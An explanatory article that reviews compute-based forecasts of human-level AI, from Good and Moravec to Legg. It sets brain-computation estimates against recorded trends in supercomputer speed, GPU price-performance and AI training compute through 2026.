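# Compute-based forecasts of human-level AI from 2010 to 2018, scored against what happened by December 2026

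## How a forecast from computing power works

A compute-based forecast of human-level AI uses trends in hardware to predict when machines will be able to do the cognitive work that people do. The forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain performs, then finds how much computation a given sum of money buys and how fast that amount is growing, and projects when it will match the brain. The mathematician I. J. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec made such forecasts in the 1970s. Between about 2010 and 2018, others took up the method, including Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, the computer scientist Rich Sutton and the research group AI Impacts. Some of the dates they predicted have now passed, and others are a few years away.

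Forecasting from computing power was attractive because the inputs were already available. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names two of them, a long and fairly smooth history of falling computer prices and rough bounds on how much computation the brain does. There is no comparable record of progress in ideas.

### Operations, prices, and running versus training

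A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. Total computation is counted in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs each second. Older forecasts used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which is close enough to FLOP/s for this purpose. In an April 2015 post, Katja Grace of AI Impacts converted 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s (Grace 2015), while counting each instruction as one FLOP gives 10^14. The difference shifts a typical forecast by two or three years.

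Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. Forecasters often called its growth "Moore's law", although Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, was writing about how many components fit on a chip. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed keeping the name but applying it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, since engineers might find ways to make computing cheaper without shrinking transistors.

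Running a program that does what a brain does, as fast as a brain does it, takes some number of FLOP/s for as long as the program works. Training, the process that produces the program, takes a total number of FLOP. Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from about five million games, and the system had to run throughout all of them. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, which is about a billion seconds. If training a mind took that much computation, it would take thirty years on one such machine and eleven days on a thousand. A laboratory can therefore own enough hardware to run a brain-sized program long before it has enough to train one in a practical amount of time.

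### The formula

Most of these forecasts come down to one line of arithmetic:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(computation needed ÷ computation affordable now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two amounts. If matching the brain takes 1,000 times the computing power the budget buys today, the gap is about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply an amount by 1,024. Closing it takes about 15 years if price-performance doubles every 18 months, or 25 years if it doubles every 30 months.

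The doubling time affects the forecast more than the brain estimate does, because it multiplies the entire gap. A brain estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 doublings, which is 5 years at the faster pace and about 8 at the slower. Bostrom, working with doublings of 12 and 18 months, got three to five years for the same error. In the example, a forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 18 months when the truth is 30 misses by ten years. To miss by as much through the brain estimate, he would have to set it a hundred times too low.

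What counts as "affordable now" also depends on the forecaster's choice of budget, because it is price-performance multiplied by that budget. Spending a thousand times more closes a thousandfold gap today, with no progress in chips. Two forecasters can agree about the brain's computing power and about Moore's law and still give dates decades apart if one sets the budget at the price of a home computer and the other at the price of a national laboratory.

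### Good and Moravec

Good's early guesses about machine intelligence owed little to hardware trends. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) collects them. In 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain in 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he put the date at 1978. By 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, before the century ended.

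The version that resembles later forecasts appeared in Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, which sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Good assumed that the brain has about 10^12 neurons and that the long trend of miniaturization would continue, and he forecast a machine of roughly human ability in 1993, give or take ten years. Muehlhauser quotes "c. 1994 ± 10" for the ultraintelligent machine. The one-year gap fits Good's belief that a good enough machine would quickly design a better one. His neuron count was about ten times too high (the modern figure is 86 billion), which by the formula shifted his date by only a few years.

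Moravec did more than anyone to turn the idea into a calculation, and he redid it several times. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) is his own history of the numbers. In 1974 he counted switching operations in the brain and got about 10^12 per second, compared with 10^6 for the computers AI researchers then used. Transistor prices were falling a hundredfold each decade, so closing the millionfold gap on a fixed budget would have taken thirty years. Moravec predicted ten, supposing that a government would spend a few billion dollars, on the scale of the Apollo programme, to wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) repeated both the factor of a million and the ten years. Nobody offered the money, and by the end of the decade he was predicting that it would take twenty years and a supercomputer.

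In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec replaced the switching count with an estimate based on the retina, whose function he thought he understood. He put the retina's work at 10^9 operations per second, scaled that up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13 for the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that figure before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. By the formula, a budget ten thousand times smaller delays the date by 13.3 doublings, or twenty years at 18 months each.

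Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec scaled by volume because neurons in the brain are much bigger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose to 10^14. That alone would have pushed the date back by about five years, but it hardly moved because he judged that price-performance was improving faster. It had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected suitable machines in the 2020s. He knew that supercomputers would have the power within a decade, but thought no one would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when human labor was so cheap, so he set the threshold at a "brain" costing about $1,000. Grace found this puzzling in 2015, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about a million dollars.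 Using her threshold brings the date forward by more than a decade.

By 2009, Moravec saw that computing costs were falling more slowly, as Grace also records. Home computers then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, and he allowed another 20 or 30 years for the remaining ten-thousandfold increase, which implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months. Commentators still disagree about which of these dates to hold him to.

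Among the forecasts Muehlhauser examined, only three published between 1971 and 1992 gave a date for human-level AI. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

### How to put a number on the brain

Brains do not perform arithmetic on stored numbers, so any figure in FLOP/s is a translation. Forecasters have made it in three main ways.

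One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to find a piece of nervous system whose job a computer can already do, measure what the computer needs, and scale up. Moravec's retina calculation is the standard example. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the 1990s used about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

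Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

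The bigger worry is Moravec's estimate for the retina itself. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to the light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail seem to use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's estimate. There is also no agreed way to scale up to the whole brain, which is a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Scaling up Moravec's estimate gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Scaling up the neural networks gives 10^16 to 10^20, although Carlsmith is very unsure of those figures.

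A second way is to count signals at synapses, the connections between neurons. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the product to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith's count has the same structure. He uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, but assumes each neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Bostrom's firing rate is at least 100 times Carlsmith's. Researchers can at least try to measure firing rates, and this difference alone shifts the forecast date by ten years or more.

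The third approach is to simulate the brain itself. In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. Grace quotes three of these estimates. A network of simplified neurons that fire or stay silent needs 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour needs 10^22, and one that follows their chemistry needs 10^25. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the level of detail required a central unresolved question, since a faithful copy may need to include glial cells, neuromodulators and individual proteins.

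The last column of the table shows how the choice changes a forecast, with Moravec's 1998 figure as the baseline and a doubling time of 18 months.

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 | 5 years earlier |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | baseline |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals at every synapse | 10^17 | 15 years later |
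| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simplified firing neurons | 10^18 | 20 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Electrical behaviour of cells | 10^22 | 40 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Chemistry of cells | 10^25 | 55 years later |

Kurzweil's widely quoted estimate of 10^16 falls between Moravec's and Bostrom's. The estimates in the table span twelve orders of magnitude, which would take sixty years to cover at a doubling time of 18 months and a hundred years at 30 months.

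Much of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the brain's job with efficient programs. He said that his 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron were probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and that he was estimating the combined function of groups of a thousand. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to reproduce the brain's mechanism. The low figures are the relevant ones for AI, and the emulation figures closer to an upper limit, if intelligence depends on what the circuits compute, but the low figures are too low if it depends on details that no one yet knows how to summarize. In 1998, Bostrom expected that standard elements could replace most of the detail, and he used Moravec's 10^14 and his own 10^17 operations per second as bounds. Starting from the fastest supercomputer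 of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, he forecast that hardware would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

Carlsmith made the most careful attempt to relate the brain to computing power, consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain performs, which is a narrower question than what the brain is equivalent to. He compared the problem to that of a builder who has only bricks and wants to cross a river that already has a steel bridge. The steel bridge has no true equivalent in bricks, but studying it can help the builder settle on a number of bricks that would be enough, while leaving open whether far fewer would do.

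Carlsmith gave most weight to the synapse count, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. As a cross-check, he took an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP/s at the speed of human vision, guessed what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and scaled up to get 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He called his inputs "very made-up". He also considered a limit from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain's requirement could still be higher, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary FLOP, but many of the experts thought it was far lower. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

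Estimates have changed little since. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and explains that it gives a range because the question has no canonical answer.

### Software, and what the record can settle

A forecaster therefore has to account for the computation needed, the computation available at each date, and the software that would turn that computation into human-level AI. The formula covers only the first two. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about all such models, which assume that brain-equivalent compute leads to general intelligence, though nobody has demonstrated that it does.

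People have disagreed about that step since the method began. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders and Moravec's adviser, argued in the 1970s that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that in computer vision, ability had kept pace with hardware. Programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow a patch of grey at 10, and follow a road at 100. He also noticed that as computers became more powerful, learning from examples replaced hand-written rules, and he expected factories to train programs on computers a thousand times more powerful than the robots that would use them.

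Bostrom looked to neuroscience for the design of human-level AI, and doubted that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with billions of connections. In 2015, Grace described two extremes, one where the ideas behind the brain are easy to find and human-level AI follows soon after the hardware, and another where they are so hard to find that no plausible amount of hardware can make up for not having them. She thought the truth lay somewhere between, which would still make human-level AI unusually likely to arrive around the time hardware matches the brain's computing power.

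As Carlsmith points out, training uses computation and data to produce software that no one would know how to write directly. To the extent that training works, forecasters can treat part of the software problem as a second quantity of computation, much larger than the amount needed to run the software, and estimate its size and price. Moravec foresaw that training and use would separate, but his threshold was still the price of a machine that runs the finished program.

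Of the three parts of a forecast, available computation is the easiest to score, because prices, budgets and training run sizes are recorded and can be compared with the forecaster's starting price and doubling time. Hardware dates can also be checked, using each forecaster's own estimate of the brain's computation. That estimate itself cannot be checked. A machine that matched people at everything while running at 10^15 FLOP/s would prove that 10^15 is sufficient but would not establish the minimum, and a machine of that speed that fell short might only have poor software. Software can be scored by comparing what AI systems can do by December 2026 with each forecaster's definition of human-level. Good's forecast window closed in 2004, but forecasts with dates still ahead can be scored on their inputs, their intermediate milestones and any probability the forecaster gave to years that have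 now passed.

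## What happened to hardware and training compute, 2010 to 2026

Computing grew at very different rates between 2010 and 2026, depending on the measure. The top speed on the public supercomputer ranking rose about 850-fold. The speed a dollar could buy in graphics chips, the hardware behind most AI, rose roughly 100- to 200-fold. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew ten thousandfold after 2020 alone. A forecast that "computers" would reach 10^16 or 10^17 FLOP/s by a certain year could therefore be right about supercomputers at national laboratories and badly wrong about desktops. A forecaster could also get both right without predicting how large training runs would become.

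### The fastest supercomputers

Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. TOP500's *November 2010* (2010) listed China's Tianhe-1A first at 2.57 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s), ahead of the American Jaguar at 1.75. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) listed Tianhe-2 first at 33.86 petaflop/s, and its *Highlights* (2020) listed Japan's Fugaku first at 442.

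Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass an exaflop/s (10^18 FLOP/s), with a score of 1.102 exaflop/s (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2022). It may not have been the first in the world, since by many accounts China already had two exascale systems running, one of them for more than a year (insideHPC, *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List*, 2022). Neither was submitted for ranking. LineShine, a Chinese system in Shenzhen, is first on the latest list, from November 2026, at 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026).

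| List | Fastest machine | Speed at 64 bits (FLOP/s) | Speed on the mixed-precision test (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 2.6 × 10^15 | – |
| November 2015 | Tianhe-2 | 3.4 × 10^16 | – |
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 4.4 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^18 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.1 × 10^18 | 6.9 × 10^18 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 7.9 × 10^18 |

The speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 16 months from 2010 to 2020, and about every 31 months after that. It had doubled about every 15 months between Bostrom's 1998 starting point, a machine of 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and Tianhe-1A in 2010. The fastest machine passed his upper bound for the brain, 10^17 operations per second, between 2017, when China's TaihuLight led at 93 petaflop/s, and 2020. That was within his forecast window of 2015 to 2024.

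The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer rises in jumps because a single government purchase can change it. Tianhe-2, for example, was already two years old when it led the 2015 list. The speed of the machine at the bottom of the ranking is steadier, and its growth slowed earlier. According to TOP500, the 500th machine became 90% faster each year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% faster each year after that. Between late 2015 and late 2020, the speed needed to make the list rose from 206 teraflop/s (10^12 FLOP/s) to 1.32 petaflop/s, or about 45% a year. Extrapolating in 2008 from the previous fourteen years would have given a doubling time of 13 months, but the actual doubling time over the next twelve years was closer to 20 months.

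The ranking also no longer includes the largest computers, because companies that build data centres for AI seldom enter them, although Microsoft's Eagle stands seventh. Only 27 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest ever, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) attributes this to AI data centres taking the new hardware. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the site's peak is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. El Capitan in California has the best score on TOP500's mixed-precision test, which lets a machine do most of its work in lower-precision numbers, at 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a theoretical peak and the other a measurement,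 but the figure for Colossus 2 is about ninety times larger, so it would probably still be well ahead if both were measured the same way.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

For most of the forecasts, the price of computing matters more than the speed of the best machine. The longest useful record is of graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers first sold these chips for video games, and AI developers adopted them because they do many simple calculations at once. In 2022 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, fitted a trend to the speed per dollar of 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021, measured with 32-bit numbers. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

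Among the 26 GPUs in the set that AI researchers commonly used, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. The interval for this estimate is much wider, 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from the full set may be chance. Epoch AI suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories moving to better chips over time. Among the GPUs with the best price-performance in any given month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

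Forecasters in the 2010s had no such agreed figure for how long computing per dollar took to double. Muehlhauser and a co-author estimated 1.6 years in 2014 from a mix of processors, and the Median Group, another research organisation, got 1.5 years for GPUs in 2018. Epoch AI found problems in the Median Group's estimates, which the group then corrected. A 2019 analysis by Bergal found 4.4 years at 32 bits and 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit operation. Over ten years, a doubling time of 1.5 years cuts the price of computing by a factor of 100, compared with 17 for 2.46 years and just under 5 for 4.4 years.

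The pace has picked up since. For 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of the AI chips bought each quarter by what they cost. In constant 2025 dollars, price-performance grew about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then grew at a rate of roughly a doubling a year as spending moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A three-year window that ends just after such a jump is weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same doubling time. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was at launch in 2016.

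Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that across 102 of NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, speed doubled every 1.67 years at 32 bits and every 1.43 years at 16 bits, while launch prices doubled about every five years. Dividing speed by price gives a price-performance doubling time of about 2.5 years at 32 bits and 2.0 years at 16 bits, before adjusting for inflation. These are very close to Epoch AI's two figures from 2022, which is reassuring because the two groups used different chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the faster growth at 16 bits to hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA added in 2016, and circuits specialised for the matrix calculations of neural networks, which it added in 2017. Together, the two changes raised 16-bit speed about tenfold.

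Joining Epoch AI's two series shows that computing per dollar rose about a hundredfold from the end of 2010 to the end of 2025 on the trend for all GPUs, or a little under two hundredfold on the trend for those used in AI. An 18-month doubling, the usual reading of Moore's law in such forecasts, would have given a thousandfold increase. The shortfall is two and a half to three and a half doublings, so a forecast that relied on price alone and assumed an 18-month doubling was four or five years ahead of actual hardware by 2025, and the gap was still growing.

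### Converting between precisions

Computers calculate faster when they store each number in fewer binary digits, or bits. The numbers are then less exact, but neural networks tolerate a great deal of inexactness. Fugaku reaches 442 petaflop/s on Linpack at 64 bits and has a peak above 2,000 petaflop/s at 16 bits. Because of the 16-bit figure, people were calling it an exascale machine two years before Frontier. Rankings also change with precision. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) shows LineShine first at 64 bits but fourth on the mixed-precision test. It ranks lower on that test because it has no circuits specialised for short numbers.

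Epoch AI deals with this by counting bit-operations, a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The average dollar that buyers spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by the bit width turns this into FLOP/s:

- at 32 bits, 1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 32 ≈ 4.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar
- at 16 bits, 1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 ≈ 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar
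- at 8 bits, 1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 8 = 1.75 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar

Estimates of the brain's computing power rarely specify a bit width, even though the bit width affects the cost of matching them. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s costs about $23,000 in chips at 32 bits and $5,700 at 8. That factor of four is two doublings, or more than three years of progress at the recent rate. A forecaster in 2010 would most naturally have meant 32 or 64 bits, while AI developers now do much of their work in 16 or fewer, so the 32-bit figure is a stricter test than the 8-bit one.

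The rule that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed fails at the extremes. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's chips are about 16 times slower at 64 bits than at 32, or more, rather than twice as slow, because NVIDIA gives less and less of the chip to scientific arithmetic. A dollar therefore buys less than 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s at 64 bits, and TOP500 speeds can't be compared directly with those of AI chips. NVIDIA's B300 does about three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, rather than twice as many, so a bit-operation count taken at 4 bits would overstate its 8-bit speed by about half.

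Epoch AI's figure also covers only the chip, but a data centre needs servers, networking, buildings and a power supply too. Epoch AI estimates that a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capital cost of $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At the average price-performance of late 2025, the chips alone would cost about $11,000 per H100 equivalent. This suggests that the full price of computing is perhaps four or five times the chip price, and that hardware meeting Carlsmith's estimate for the brain would cost about $100,000 at 32-bit precision.

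Assuming that chips run at peak speed is also generous. NVIDIA's chips have gained computing speed much faster than memory speed, which doubled only about every 3.3 years, and a chip that has to wait for data runs below its peak. Peak speed can also understate progress, because better memory and better links between chips can matter as much as extra arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

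### The largest training runs

Training compute followed a different course from the other two records. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly the speed of Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In the decades before 2010, researchers' budgets had hardly changed and cheaper computing accounted for nearly all the growth, so it was reasonable for forecasters writing around 2010 to assume a fixed budget.

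The training compute of frontier language models, meaning the five largest at any time, has grown about fivefold per year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold). That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Outside guesses for the biggest models of 2026 start a little above 10^27. Because the leading developers do not publish the number, these guesses are based on chip memory, power supplies and prices, and could easily be off by a factor of two or three. If they are right, the record has grown more slowly since Grok 4 than the trend, which would have put the largest run at about 2.5 × 10^27 by the summer of 2026. The hardware would have allowed a run of that size, since Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's entire run in under two weeks,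 even at a third of its peak speed.

Even with full disclosure, people would disagree about which computation to count. Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and, since late 2024, has also taught it to reason through problems at length. Until then, developers typically put a hundred times more computation into pre-training than into post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training computation about tenfold and get the same performance. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model to produce GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though it very probably took less computation to train.

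The most heavily trained models are therefore not always the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded that threshold without clearly beating competitors' best models. A forecast that tied ability to the size of the largest run would have looked worse in 2025 than one that tied it to a laboratory's total compute, since GPT-5's experiments probably used more compute than GPT-4.5's did. And if a large model generates training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's training compute should count toward the small one's total. Such differences can change a single entry severalfold, but they are small beside 10,000-fold growth.

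### More chips, better chips, longer runs

Developers can enlarge a training run by using more chips, using faster ones, or running them for longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier models grew about 1.4 times a year from 2020. Based on Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at 16 bits grew about 1.6 times a year. If total training compute grew five times a year, the number of chips must have grown about 2.2 times a year.

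| What grew | Factor per year | Share of the growth, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.2 | 49% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.6 | 30% |
| Length of the run | 1.4 | 21% |

The number of chips is a remainder, so any error in the other two rows affects it. Epoch AI attributes a larger share of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, about a third.

Higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute, counted in doublings. The cost of a training run depends on the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of each chip. Each year these grew by factors of 2.2, 1.4 and about 1.15 respectively, with the last based on NVIDIA's launch prices. Together they raise the cost about 3.5 times a year, the same rate given by Epoch AI's dashboard of trends. The remaining growth in compute, about 1.4 times a year, came from cheaper computing.

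The largest training run of 2026 used about 10,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2020. On a constant budget, price-performance growth of 35% to 49% a year would have allowed an increase of only about six to ten times, so developers got the remaining factor of a thousand or more by spending more. Similarly, in the 2010s training compute doubled every six months and price-performance every 2.46 years, so cheaper chips account for only about a fifth of the doublings.

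AI chip sales provide a separate check because they cover the whole market, not just a few record training runs. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $3.8 billion of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold rise in constant dollars. Price-performance rose 2.5 times over the same period, so spending again accounts for three-quarters of the growth in computing power bought.

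Training runs can only get so long, because a developer who trains for too long is stuck with old chips and methods while rivals start later with better ones. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects the trend to reach it around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

### What the runs and the data centres cost

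Training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less, but a worked example in the same article used $200 million for its pre-training and $2 million for its post-training. Estimates of training costs normally vary this much. These figures exclude the experiments before a final run, which now cost far more than the run itself. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including final runs, and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

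Since then, spending on computing has grown beyond the scale of a single training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That includes the cost of serving customers, so it does not measure training spending alone, but it does show how much hardware a successful AI company can now afford. Customers' payments are a source of funds that did not exist when forecasters were asking what a government might spend. Moravec's Apollo-sized budget of 1974 was a few billion dollars. Chip purchases alone came to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025.

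New Carlisle cost $35 billion, enough to pay for seventy training runs the size of Grok 4's at $500 million each. This comparison slightly understates the run's cost, because the $500 million covers only some months' use of hardware that lasts for years. A one-gigawatt site, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, so the computing capacity of 2028 is already partly visible. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the size of Colossus 2. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half as fast as the largest training runs grew after 2020. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by using a larger share of it, and chips are also needed to serve paying customers.

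## Shane Legg's forecast of 2009 to 2011

Shane Legg published his forecast on his blog, where he reviewed his predictions at the end of each year. The fullest version is *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), which he posted that December while he was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute in London, before he co-founded DeepMind. He gave a date for "roughly human level AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a name he had suggested some years earlier for AI that can do many kinds of things, not just play poker or transcribe speech.

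Legg used hardware trends to argue that computing would soon be so plentiful that the date of human-level AI would depend on something else. Unlike Moravec and Bostrom, he did not estimate the brain's computing power in the post, but his hardware figures are specific enough to score.

### The hardware figures

Legg had plotted the estimated Linpack scores of the world's fastest computers over fifty years. He extended the graph with two machines under construction and, more speculatively, a first exaflop/s machine in 2019, which IBM was discussing how to build. From this he predicted about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed somewhat after 2020.

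The prediction for 2020 was slightly too high. Fugaku, the fastest ranked machine that November, ran at a bit under half the predicted speed, and no ranked machine passed 10^18 until Frontier in 2022. Speeds needed to double every 14 months from November 2010 to reach the target, but they doubled every 16. Legg had written "about" and "roughly", and Fugaku did exceed 10^18 on the mixed-precision test, so the prediction was close for one made ten years ahead.

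The prediction for 2030 will almost certainly fail on the measure he used. The leader of the November 2026 TOP500 list is 45 times slower than the speed Legg predicted for 2030. To close that gap by November 2029, the top speed would have to double every six and a half months, but since 2020 each doubling has taken about 31 months. The combined speed of all 500 ranked machines is 1.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s, according to a Chinese report on the list, *All-CPU Architecture, China's LineShine Retains World First* (Weng, 2026). That is a fifth of what Legg expected from one computer.

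That list does not include AI data centres, however. The 16-bit peak of Colossus 2 is fifteen times Legg's figure, and it came more than three years before his date. At the 64-bit precision that Linpack uses, its peak would be at most about 5 × 10^19. Legg was therefore right about the computing available for AI, although he was wrong about the machines on his graph.

Legg reported that a desktop PC with two high-end graphics cards already reached about 10^13 FLOP/s when multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers. That was accurate as a peak speed, since AMD's fastest card at the time, the Radeon HD 5970, could do about 4.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

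Legg had been bolder about desktops in a talk two months earlier. Wood (2009), *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, records that on the final slide Legg assumed desktops running at 10^15 FLOP/s would be widely available by the early 2020s and the supercomputers of the time would reach 10^18. Wood called the desktop figure "a fairly modest extrapolation of current trends in computing". Legg was right about the supercomputers, but two NVIDIA RTX 4090s, the fastest gaming cards of late 2022, had a combined peak of about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 32 bits, a sixth of his desktop figure. Only this part of his forecast depended on the price of computing, which fell more slowly than he assumed.

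His remark about graphics cards was more useful than his graph. He had read a paper in which weaker versions of the same cards trained deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. When a reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts and that computer hardware was on the wrong path, Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. A chip with a hundred times as many cores, each running at a tenth of the speed, would therefore do ten times the work on the same energy, if the work can be split up. The brain does something similar with slow neurons, and the graphics chips that most AI now runs on were moving in that direction.

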